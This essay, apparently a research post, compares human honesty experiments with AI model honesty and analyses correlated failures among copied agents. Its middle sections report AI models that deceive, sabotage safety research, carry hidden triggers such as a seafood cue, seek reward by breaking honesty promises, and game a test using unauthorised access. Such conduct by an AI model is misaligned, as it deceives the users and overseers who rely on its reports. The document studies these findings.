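*Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, distinguishes stability from consistency. Stability means showing a trait repeatedly in similar situations, such as being temperate at one restaurant after another. Consistency also requires showing it in other relevant situations, such as when drinking at home or with friends.

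The evidence for stability over time is much stronger. Krahe reports correlations of 0.70 and above for personality ratings repeated up to 30 years apart, although many of these are self-ratings, which may only show that people's beliefs about themselves are stable. In Duch and colleagues' experiment, which measured actual lying, most participants kept to one kind of behaviour over ten periods, but all ten took place in one session of about 90 minutes.

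In one experiment in *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, 65 people did two different tasks about a week apart. In the first, they placed 30 balls one at a time and lost money whenever they followed an arbitrary rule about where to put them. On average they followed it for 22 of the 30. In the second, they reported die rolls for money, and those who had followed the rule more often reported lower numbers. The correlation was −0.29, close in size to the highest figure for the schoolchildren. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.05 to −0.50. Luck in the dice also weakens the correlation, so the tendencies to follow rules and to report honestly are probably more strongly linked than the figure suggests.

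This links one experimental task to another, but an employer would want to know whether either task predicts theft from a till. The schoolchildren's tests, which took place in classrooms and at parties, were closer to everyday life and had the weakest correlations.

Everyone can become less honest while the ranking of people by honesty stays the same. In *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*, participants twice played a game in which they could lie about something only they knew, and they were markedly more dishonest the second time, whatever they had done in between. In *Beyond monetary value*, participants had repeated chances to cheat while judging people's gender. Among those who worked for money, the cheating rate rose from 11 percent in the first block of trials to 45 percent in the last. Someone who tested these people only at the start would have thought most of them honest.

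### Money and the risk of punishment

The most obvious trigger for dishonesty is a larger gain from lying. The strongest evidence is still the experiment by Gibson and colleagues, which varied how much money the same students gave up by telling the truth. Truth-telling fell by about 17 percent for each additional 0.30 francs it cost them. Sex and field of study also seemed to matter, but not once the researchers accounted for how strongly each student valued truthfulness.

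Experiments that offer different sums to different people usually find that the amount affects lying much less. In *Would you lie about your mother's birthday?* (2024), von Loessl, Bühren and colleagues asked about 1,900 Germans to enter their mother's date of birth. In the main paid versions, the payment was 50 cents times the day plus 10 cents times the month, so 31 December paid the most, 16.70 euros. One group was certain to receive the money, a second had a one in ten chance of receiving it, and a third had a one in ten chance of receiving ten times as much. People lied only when there was real money to gain, and not by much, but the size of the payment and the chance of receiving it made little difference.

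*Beyond monetary value* also found no significant difference in cheating between rewards of 10 and 50 yuan. The kind of reward mattered more. People working for a score cheated at a rate of 46 percent, compared with 28 percent for those working for money. So a gain can trigger cheating, but researchers cannot assume that the temptation grows in proportion to the gain.

The risk of punishment has a clearer effect. Von Loessl and colleagues describe a die-roll experiment by Thielmann and Hilbig in which people became much less willing to lie as the chance of getting caught and the penalty rose. The economist Gary Becker's theory of crime predicts this for people who weigh expected gains against expected losses.

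The later rounds of the experiment by Duch and colleagues show how such a calculation works. The experimenters audited some declarations, applied the deduction to the person's full income and added a fine of half the hidden amount. At a deduction rate of 20 percent, hiding 100 units avoided a deduction of 20, but a quarter of that would have come back to the person anyway, so the saving was 15. An audit cancelled the saving and added a fine of 50. If the fines did not come back to the group, hiding income paid on average only when the chance of an audit was below 15/65, or about 23 percent. A person who cared only about money and did not mind risk would hide all their income if the chance was lower than that and declare all of it if the chance was higher.

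Such a person would look like a conditional type but would be an exploitative one. The types describe conduct when a person can gain by cheating and nobody can trace it, and a serious risk of an audit removes both conditions. An employer who installs cameras may see theft stop at every till even though the clerks are no more honest than before. Their honest conduct under the cameras is therefore weak evidence of how they will behave when the cameras break.

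### Excuses

Some people may cheat only when they can tell themselves that it is not really cheating. In the usual die-roll task, participants can roll again to check the die, so someone who rolls a 2 and then a 5 can report the 5 and tell themselves that they did at least see it. Von Loessl and colleagues report that Shalvi and colleagues found less evidence of lying when they allowed only one roll. One explanation is that the extra rolls gave participants an excuse. This fits the behaviour of the people in the virtual-coin experiment who kept tossing until they got white.

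People can also use a good cause as an excuse for dishonesty. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, participants reported rolling more doubles when a charity could benefit at no cost to them. They also completed questionnaires about their moral values, but within each version of the experiment, no correlation between their scores and the doubles they reported was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

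Some plausible excuses for cheating have no clear effect on how people behave. *Does helping now excuse cheating later?* tested whether doing a good deed makes children feel entitled to misbehave. Of the 96 children, 82 percent cheated at least once after the experimenter left the room. Children who had first done something good and children who had first done something bad both cheated an average of 11.4 times. The control group averaged 13.3, a difference well within what chance would produce. In the experiment by Duch and colleagues, whether people had earned their income by adding numbers or received part of it as a random bonus made no difference to their honesty, although one might expect people to feel more entitled to hide money they had worked for.

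The evidence for this trigger is mixed. Excuses that change what the lie looks like, such as an extra roll, seem to prompt more lying than a general feeling of having behaved well, but there are too few experiments to be sure.

### Other people's lies

The clerks' rumour was about the company closing, but a rumour that other clerks are stealing might have the same effect. Colzani, Michailidou and Santos-Pinto (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on the Transmission of Honesty and Dishonesty*, tested something similar with 266 participants in Lausanne. Two people saw the same electronic die roll, and each reported a number and received that many francs, whatever the other reported. In one version, with 83 pairs, the second person saw the first person's report before making their own, and so knew whether it was a lie.

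Before seeing the report, the second person guessed what it would be. Colzani and colleagues used this guess to infer what the second person had been planning to do. In another version, where both people reported at the same time, 71 percent of those who told the truth expected their partner to tell the truth, and 91 percent of those who lied expected their partner to lie. The table shows how much the second person overstated the roll on average, in francs.

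| | Saw the partner tell the truth | Saw the partner lie |
|---|---|---|
| Had expected the truth | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| Had expected a lie | 1.50 | 2.23 |

People who had expected the truth lied far more if they saw a lie instead. People who had expected a lie lied somewhat less if they saw the truth, but the difference was not statistically significant. Colzani and colleagues conclude that lying is contagious but truth-telling is not. They cite a similar result from an experiment on tax evasion, where examples of low compliance increased evasion but examples of high compliance did not reduce it.

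The second half of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A drop from 2.23 to 1.50 francs is about a third, and it may have missed significance only because the groups were small. The first half also has a problem. Both people saw the same roll, and a low number gave both of them more to gain by lying. Those who saw their partner lie had probably seen lower rolls, on average, than those who saw their partner tell the truth, so they might have lied more even without an example to follow.

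Ignoring expectations, 46 percent of the second group of reporters lied after seeing the truth and 73 percent lied after seeing a lie. If the roll did not affect whether they lied, and seeing a lie made nobody more honest, about 46 percent would have lied in either case and 27 percent in neither. The remaining 26 percent or so would be conditional types who lie only after seeing a lie.

Duch and colleagues found something different. After each of the ten periods, their participants learned how much they had received from the other three group members' deductions. In two of the three countries, lying did not depend strongly on what the others did. It also made no difference whether people stayed in the same group or joined a new one every period.

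The two experiments may not conflict. In Lausanne, people saw one partner tell one unmistakable lie just before their own decision. In the experiment by Duch and colleagues, they saw a pooled sum, and a small sum could mean that the others had hidden their income or were bad at arithmetic. Both results would make sense if people respond to clear evidence of cheating and mostly ignore vague signs of it. But people in the country where lying did depend more on others saw the same vague signs, so how strongly people respond to signs of cheating probably also varies between populations.

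### A disposition as a map

All of this supports treating a disposition as a function, *d*(*s*), that gives a person's probability of cheating in each situation *s*, rather than as a fixed amount of honesty. A test in one situation estimates one value of the function. A test that mixes situations estimates a weighted average, Σ *w*(*s*)*d*(*s*), where *w*(*s*) is the share of the test spent in situation *s*. Changing the mix can therefore change the result even if the person stays the same.

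Take a student in the experiment by Gibson and colleagues who told the truth when it cost 0.30 or 0.60 francs and lied when it cost 0.90 or 1.20. An experimenter who tested only one price would have called this student honest or dishonest, depending on the price. The student's average lying rate across the four prices is 50 percent, which does not describe what the student did at any price.

If anything about a person's honesty is stable, it is how their probability of being honest varies with the situation. No finite number of tests can establish that someone is an honest type, because that also depends on situations nobody has tested. Doris points out that tests with little temptation hardly help, because almost anyone would pass them. Even the probability for one situation is hard to measure in a person. Estimating it takes repeated trials in the same situation, but someone who has already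 played the game once and got away with lying is no longer in the same situation.

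## What a human honesty rate can say about one trained disposition

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that at most 39 percent of their students were honest types. An employer who picked a clerk at random from a crowd could use that figure to infer that the clerk had about a 40 percent chance of being an honest type. The same inference doesn't work for a new AI model because, although models learn from human writing, they aren't picked at random from a group of people.

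### From a group to one of its members

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed that group figures can mislead about individuals. In the 1930 US census, the correlation across the 48 states between the share of residents born abroad and the share who were illiterate was −0.53, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Across individuals the correlation was 0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than other people. The signs differ because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was unusually literate. Inferring facts about individuals from group figures is now called the ecological fallacy.

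Duch and colleagues found that consistent honesty was much more common among their Chilean participants than among their British ones. This doesn't mean that a model trained on Chilean text would be more honest than one trained on British text, because the Chileans who write most of the text may not be the honest ones.

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, used six sets of repeated measurements to compare how much people differed from one another with how much each person varied over time. The averages agreed fairly well, but the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. So even if we knew accurately how honesty varies across a thousand clerks, we would know little about how one clerk's honesty varies from day to day.

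A group's rate can sometimes support a sound inference about one member. If an employer picks one of the thousand clerks at random and knows nothing else, 40 percent is the right probability that the clerk is an honest type. If the employer then learns that the clerk is British and quick at sums, both facts matter, because honesty in Duch and colleagues' experiment varied with country and with skill at adding. Each new fact puts the clerk in a different group with a different rate, and it is often unclear which group to use.

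Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, there is one probability that the clerk is honest given one description and another given a fuller description, but there need not be a single probability apart from any description.

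A model also belongs to many classes. It could count as a product of human culture, as an AI model, or as an AI model from a particular company that has passed that company's tests. The 39 percent doesn't apply to any of these classes.

### Why training is not a lottery

The inference to 40 percent would be sound if training picked one person at random and gave the model that person's disposition, and if nothing afterwards favoured one type over another.

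The text that developers train models on is not a representative sample of people. Some people write a great deal, most publish almost nothing, and novels add many invented villains. Text is also a poor record of untraceable cheating, because nobody else saw it happen and the cheats have little reason to write about it. A model can therefore learn a lot from text about how people discuss honesty, but much less about how often they report a die roll honestly when nobody else can see it.

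Even a fair lottery would stop being fair if a developer rejected some of the results. Suppose a lottery produces honest, exploitative and conditional types with probabilities of 40, 20 and 40 percent, and a developer discards every model that cheats in a test where the trigger is absent. The exploitative types all fail and the others pass, so among the remaining models the honest and conditional shares each rise from 40 to 50 percent.

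What matters, then, is what training actually draws on and what it favours.

### Characters learned from text

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes one way human dispositions could enter a model. In the first phase of training, the model learns to predict how a document continues. The documents include forum arguments and stories with psychologically complex characters, so accurate prediction requires simulating many kinds of people. Anthropic calls these simulated characters personas. A developer can then write a document as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model fills in the assistant's lines.

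Anthropic's central claim is that later training refines the assistant's character, but the assistant remains a human-like persona. The theory would explain some odd behaviour that nobody set out to train, such as when Claude promised to bring snacks to Anthropic's staff in person, dressed in a blazer and tie.

If the theory is right, the mix of types in a model depends on how thoroughly later training selects a character. Let *p*(*c*, *s*) be the probability that a copy in situation *s* plays character *c*, and let *h*(*c*, *s*) be the probability that *c* cheats in *s*. The model's disposition is then *d*(*s*) = Σ *p*(*c*, *s*)*h*(*c*, *s*), summed over all characters. If selection is complete, every copy plays the same character and the model has that character's disposition.

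If selection is incomplete, different copies can play different characters. Suppose each copy has a 40 percent chance of playing an honest clerk, a 20 percent chance of playing a constant thief and a 40 percent chance of playing a conditional clerk, and keeps that character for the rest of the day. A thousand copies of a single model would then include about 400 honest clerks, 200 thieves and 400 conditional clerks, which is the same mixture as in the human case.

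This mixture would be less stable than the human one, because *p*, the chance that a copy plays the thief, also depends on the situation. Rewriting the staff handbook wouldn't change the characters of a thousand employees, but adding a sentence to the system prompt that makes the thief a better fit for the conversation would raise *p* in every copy at once.

An experiment with a very small model suggests that chance can decide which character training selects. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the same model 60 times with the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most of the prompts were about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, others professed love for the universe or loyalty to the Party, and some wrote hyphenated word salad. Yet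 each model was largely consistent from one question to the next.

That resembles a lottery with one draw per model, as in the reply from copying, but the results look nothing like a sample of the public. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project, and commercial developers do not normally let a model set its own rewards without criteria.

Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of why current assistants behave as they do, but less sure that it is the whole explanation. Later training might also give a model goals that do not belong to any persona. Developers greatly increased the scale of later training during 2025, and models may become less persona-like if this continues. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that the persona account fails entirely under strong training for reward, because such training favours whatever strategy earns reward,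 human-like or not.

### When narrow training changes the whole character

A small amount of extra training can change a model's character in ways that have little to do with the new material. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, describes several cases in an interview with Qureshi (2026). In one, researchers trained a helpful model to write code with security flaws. The model began to deceive users and give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and in one example praised the Nazis. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

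Evans says nobody has a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very narrow habits. His leading hypothesis is that the model infers what kind of assistant would write such code. An assistant that sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a strange character, rare in human writing, while a generally malicious one is much more familiar.

Suppose the broadly malicious character is initially a thousand times more probable than the narrow saboteur, and both would write the flawed code equally often. Seeing the code makes both more probable, but the ratio between them stays a thousand to one.

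The hypothesis also predicts that the reason for bad behaviour matters. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, that desire disappeared. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

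Harmless facts can have the same effect if together they fit a bad character. Evans's team trained a model on 90 answers about things like favourite soups and composers. None of the answers was political, but together they matched Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views.

In these models, learning one kind of misconduct led to many others, whereas among Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren, cheating on one test did little to predict stealing or lying on another. The comparison is loose, because the schoolchildren's figures are correlations between individuals and the model experiments changed a single system. But a model's dishonesty may sometimes be more general than a person's, in which case a rate of cheating at dice could badly understate how much else goes wrong when a model turns dishonest.

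Other training produces something closer to a conditional type. Evans's team trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a small number of fish and seafood recipes that contained a poisonous or harmful ingredient. The model then behaved well unless something related to the sea came up. When asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

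Few people behave worse when someone mentions the sea, so the human experiments would not have led anyone to look for this trigger. The model's average conduct on ordinary questions would have looked excellent. Evans also describes a subtler case in Claude, an ordinary commercial model. It gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned investing in Google or OpenAI.

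### Training that rewards results

Much of later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This can change a model's honesty even if the grader doesn't score honesty.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for this effect. Label each possible answer *z* = 1 if it takes a dishonest shortcut and *z* = 0 if it does not, and let *T* be the average of *z*, which is the share of answers that take the shortcut. Let *ω* be the factor by which one training step multiplies an answer's probability. The change in *T* is then

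Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *z*),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. The shortcut spreads if the answers that contain it also tend to be the ones that training makes more likely. Biologists know the general form as the Price equation, which they use to describe how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection.

Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers take the shortcut and one training step multiplies their probability by 1.5. The share rises to 15 percent, and the probability of every other answer falls by about 6 percent to keep the total at 100 percent. The odds of a shortcut therefore rise by a factor of about 1.6. After ten steps that each raise the odds by this factor, the share is about 92 percent. If it had started at 40 percent, it would have ended at nearly 99 percent.

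Under strong and lasting pressure, the starting share has little influence on where the model ends up, unless that share is zero. Training that only reweights existing answers can't amplify an answer the model never gives. The equation also applies when training favors honesty. If the grader catches shortcuts and marks them down, the covariance is negative and the shortcuts disappear.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They rewarded only answer quality, but a trait that tended to accompany good answers became more common, and one that tended to accompany bad answers became rarer. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the user suggested an answer, rewarding only correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the model.

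A *reward-seeking* model works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly, which is an obvious way to get high scores. This differs from *reward-hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that sees how to pass a programming test by cheating but refrains because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it. The model is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves like the clerks who stop stealing when the employer installs cameras.

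*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore when training should favor reward-seeking. A system can learn a separate skill for each kind of task, or it can learn to work out what the grader rewards, which may help with all of them. In the model, adding more kinds of task lets reward-seeking take over, even if it was very rare at the start, provided that it gives an average advantage in skill and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the separate skills do. Readers objected that the model leaves out the training needed to learn each skill, and that arithmetic also carries over between tasks without being reward-seeking.

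Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread, and tests it on several training methods and models. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. Neither argument depends on how many people are honest.

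### Measuring whom a model tries to please

Reward-seeking is hard to detect in a real model because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders.

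The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers used documents instead of a prompt because a model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognise the prompt as a test. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

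The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise in about 300 attempts in each case.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

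The late version behaves much like a conditional type whose honesty depends on what it believes about the grader. Its two results average to a promise-breaking rate of 48 percent, which could easily be mistaken for the rate in a human population where about half the people lie. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below where it had been, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. So the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either figure alone.

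Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 were more likely to follow the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. Their choices among the other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, which increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

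In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning can leave models with quite different dispositions, though one failed replication on a different model does not cancel the o3 result. Højmark and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, because a model may reason about graders when writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

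Some reward-seeking in AI models resembles human behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suspected the same motive in the students who reported 4 francs when they could have claimed 5.

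### Whether the human rate is too pessimistic or too optimistic

A model might well be more honest than we would expect from human honesty rates, because developers can train directly for honesty, whereas evolution and upbringing did not specifically shape people to report die rolls honestly. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting traits such as truthfulness broadly improved results on tests of good conduct. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, including improvements in areas the training did not cover, but they got much weaker results on other models. They think their training data may not have been good enough for those models, and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

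People and models also face different temptations. The students in Zurich could spend the francs they gained by lying, but a model has no living expenses. A human cheating rate partly measures how much people want money, and we have no reason to expect that part to carry over to a model. A model's closest equivalent to money may be a high score, and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as routinely taking unintended actions to get one.

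Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a further reason for hope, which is that models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training, before developers begin to shape their conduct. Knowing what honesty is does not make a model honest, but it makes the concept more likely to play a part in the model's motives. Carlsmith also points out that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that often extends to new situations. Anyone who counts strange and harmful behaviour as evidence that honesty is hard to instil should also count the many uneventful cases as evidence against this.

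In the same essay, Carlsmith questions whether safe motives have to resemble human ones. An image classifier can make mistakes that no person would make and still be reliable enough to use. A model with unfamiliar motives could also be safe if it rejects harmful options whenever they actually arise. Such a model could be trustworthy without being honest in the way people are, which weakens the link between human honesty and AI honesty.

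One reason to expect an AI to be less honest than people is that it may be better at lying without getting caught. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes considers a future AI that learns in a way similar to the human brain. He traces much of human honesty to an innate drive for the approval of others, and reports that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI far more capable than the people around it might devise lies so good that it could hardly imagine getting caught, and then nothing would hold it back. On this view, the desire for approval secures cooperation only among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another.

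Byrnes also argues the other side, that the desire for approval can grow into pride in being honest, which does not require an audience. People may even care how they would appear to a cartoon character, who cannot catch them lying. The pessimist answers that such pride needs occasional support from real life, and that people with unchecked power over others tend to start behaving badly.

The die-roll experiments bear on this dispute but do not settle it. The students who admitted to rolling a 6 gave up money when nobody could have traced a lie, so a realistic chance of being caught in that room cannot explain their honesty. But they had spent their whole lives among parents, teachers and friends who sometimes caught them lying. Their honesty that afternoon is therefore little evidence of how an agent would behave if it had never risked being caught, or no longer needed to fear it. Current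 models are not the brain-like systems Byrnes has in mind, but they also lack a human childhood, and graders have supervised much of their later training.

Carlsmith's optimism has limits too. He thinks the motives of current systems would quite plausibly look alien if people understood them properly, and that relying on such motives in systems smarter than humans is extremely dangerous. Unfamiliar motives make it harder to predict what a model will do in a new situation, even if its record so far is good.

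How well the human rate predicts a model's honesty probably depends on the situation. For a commercial model doing ordinary work, 40 percent seems too pessimistic, because developers select against obvious dishonesty and can see much of it. For a model under strong pressure to score well, or in circumstances far from its training, the human rate could be much too optimistic. A fixed adjustment would not help in both cases.

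Even a large improvement on human honesty might not be enough. Evans gives the example of a billion people using a chatbot every month, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of encountering seriously misaligned behaviour. About a million people a month would encounter it, even though a clerk who stole on one day in a thousand would be among the most honest in the company.

### What the human results do establish

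In the experiments, some people give up small sums of money to tell the truth even when nobody can trace a lie to them, so honesty does not always depend on a chance of detection. For sums of that size, Glaucon was wrong to claim that nobody would stay just with the ring of Gyges. Other people in the same room take all the money they can, so being human and growing up among other people do not guarantee honesty.

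This matters for AI because both kinds of conduct appear in human writing. A model trained on that writing starts with examples of each, and later training can amplify either one as long as its share is above zero. The human results show that both outcomes are possible, but the 39 and 22 percent rates do not determine which one a developer will get.

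## How copying changes the spread of outcomes but not the average

Suppose training has some chance of producing an exploitative model, and each of a thousand different people has the same chance of being exploitative. A thousand copies of the model would then commit as many thefts, on average, as the thousand people. Copying changes how far the actual number is likely to fall from that average, which can make serious harm either more or less likely.

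### One draw or a thousand

Suppose the company hires 1,000 clerks at random from a large population in which 20 percent are exploitative types. It is a quiet day, so only the exploitative types steal. Each till scores 1 if it comes up short and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is *m* = 0.2. The variance, which is the average squared distance from *m*, is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. In general, it equals *m*(1 − *m*).

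The variances of independent scores add, so the number of short tills has a variance of 1,000 × 0.16 = 160 and a standard deviation of √160, or about 13. The company should expect 200 short tills, and about 95 percent of companies that hired this way would have between 175 and 225.

If the company instead draws one clerk and makes a thousand copies, it has a 20 percent chance of 1,000 short tills and an 80 percent chance of none. The average is still 200. The variance is now 0.2 × 800² + 0.8 × 200² = 160,000, so the standard deviation is 400.

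If each theft costs 100 dollars, the expected loss is 20,000 dollars a day in both cases, but the company with copies will lose either nothing or 100,000 dollars. An insurer could even out the losses by covering a hundred such companies, as long as each had chosen its clerk independently. About 20 of them would have a thief at every till, with a standard deviation of 4. But if all hundred companies used copies of the same clerk, the insurer would face claims from all of them or from none.

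### Between the two extremes

Most cases lie between a thousand separate draws and a single one. The *intraclass correlation*, *r*, measures how much members of a group resemble each other compared with members of different groups. Here *r* is 0 if knowing that one till is short doesn't help predict whether the company's other tills are short, and 1 if all the tills in a company always match.

To find the variance of the total for *N* agents, add the *N* separate variances and then a covariance of *rm*(1 − *m*) for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs. This gives

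Variance = *N* *m*(1 − *m*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

The formula gives 160 when *r* = 0 and 160,000 when *r* = 1. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same formula to votes by AI agents and uses it to define an effective number of agents, *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]. This is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the average of the *N* actual agents.

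| Intraclass correlation | Standard deviation of short tills | Effective number of clerks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 42 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 127 | 10 |
| 1/6 | 164 | 6 |
| 1 | 400 | 1 |

In a large group, even a small correlation can greatly widen the spread of outcomes. At *r* = 0.01, any two clerks behave almost independently, but the standard deviation for the group is more than three times as large as it would be if all the clerks were independent.

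The beta-binomial model shows how such a correlation can arise. Suppose each clerk in the population has some probability *p* of stealing on any given day. The company draws one clerk, and each copy of that clerk independently steals with probability *p*. If we knew *p*, learning that one copy stole wouldn't change our prediction for the others. Since we don't, a theft at one till is evidence that *p* is high, so we should expect thefts at the other tills to be more likely. The correlation is the variance of *p* across the population divided by *m*(1 − *m*).

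In the model, *p* follows a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β) and the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). Setting α = 1 and β = 4 gives a mean of 0.2 and a correlation of 1/6. These values also keep the algebra simple, because the chance that *p* exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)⁴.

The company then has a 34 percent chance of drawing a clerk who steals on fewer than one day in ten, and a 6 percent chance of drawing one who steals on more than half of days. The chance that at least 500 of the 1,000 tills come up short is also about 6 percent. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives about 3 percent, so the variance alone is a poor guide to extreme outcomes.

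Statisticians call a change like this a mean-preserving spread, because it moves probability towards the extremes without changing the average. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that raising the correlation has this effect in a different model, where AI agents vote on whether to accept a proposal.

### The damage threshold

The *damage threshold* is the number of agents that must misbehave to cause serious harm. Suppose the company goes bankrupt if 500 of its 1,000 tills come up short on the same day. The chance of this is 20 percent if the clerks are copies and about 4 in 10⁹⁹ if they are hired independently, because 500 is then nearly 24 standard deviations above the mean.

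Suppose ten clerks each hold a key to the company's vault, and one thief is enough to empty it. The chance that ten independently hired clerks are all honest on a quiet day is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the vault has an 89 percent chance of being emptied. With ten copies of one clerk, the chance of it being emptied is 20 percent. The table gives this chance, in percent, when it takes more than one thief to empty the vault. The middle column uses the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 1/6.

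| Thieves needed, out of ten | Ten different people | Partly alike | Ten identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 71 | 20 |
| 2 | 62 | 49 | 20 |
| 3 | 32 | 33 | 20 |
| 4 | 12 | 21 | 20 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 20 |

Copying makes the vault safer if it takes three or fewer thieves to cause harm, and less safe if it takes four or more. With 1,000 clerks, copying starts to make the vault less safe when about 211 thieves are needed, which is just above the expected number. If fewer are needed, a group of different people is likely to include enough thieves to cause harm, while there is a good chance that the copies are all honest. If more are needed, different people almost never include enough thieves, but there is a real chance that every copy is one.

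If a theft needs three or four of the ten to take part, a group whose members are partly alike is more dangerous than one whose members are identical or independent. A company that replaced identical copies with slightly varied ones could therefore increase its risk, although the same change would greatly reduce the risk if the theft needed all ten.

### Redundant parts and common causes

Engineers deal with the same problem in machines. A *series* system fails if any part fails, while a *parallel* system fails only if all its parts do. The vault that one thief can empty is a series system, and a vault that opens only if all ten keyholders conspire is a parallel one.

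Adding spare parts protects a parallel system only if the parts don't all fail for the same reason, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of ten parts that each fail 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰. A shared cause only a hundredth as likely as an ordinary failure of one part raises that probability to 10⁻⁴. The same shared cause hardly affects a series system, where the chance that all ten parts work falls from 90.44 to 90.43 percent.

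This is the beta factor model. As the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, defines it, a fraction β of each part's failures come from a cause that disables the whole group, and the rest are independent. When failures are rare, β is nearly the same as the intraclass correlation. The regulator's own risk models use a more detailed version with a separate factor for each number of parts that fail together. For three redundant parts, let α₁, α₂ and α₃ be the fractions of failure events that disable exactly one, two or three of them, and let *Q* be the probability that a given part fails. The chance that all three are out of action is then

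(α₁*Q*)³ + (3/2)(α₁*Q*)(α₂*Q*) + α₃*Q*.

*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) reproduces estimates from US nuclear plants for 1995 to 2005. In groups of three parts, about 98.1 percent of failure events disabled one part, 1.3 percent disabled two and 0.6 percent disabled all three. If each part fails one time in a hundred, the formula gives about a 60 in a million chance of losing all three, compared with 1 in a million if failures were independent. The last term, for a single cause that disables all three, accounts for 95 percent of that chance. The 0.6 percent estimate is rough because the data included only three events in which all three parts of a group failed.

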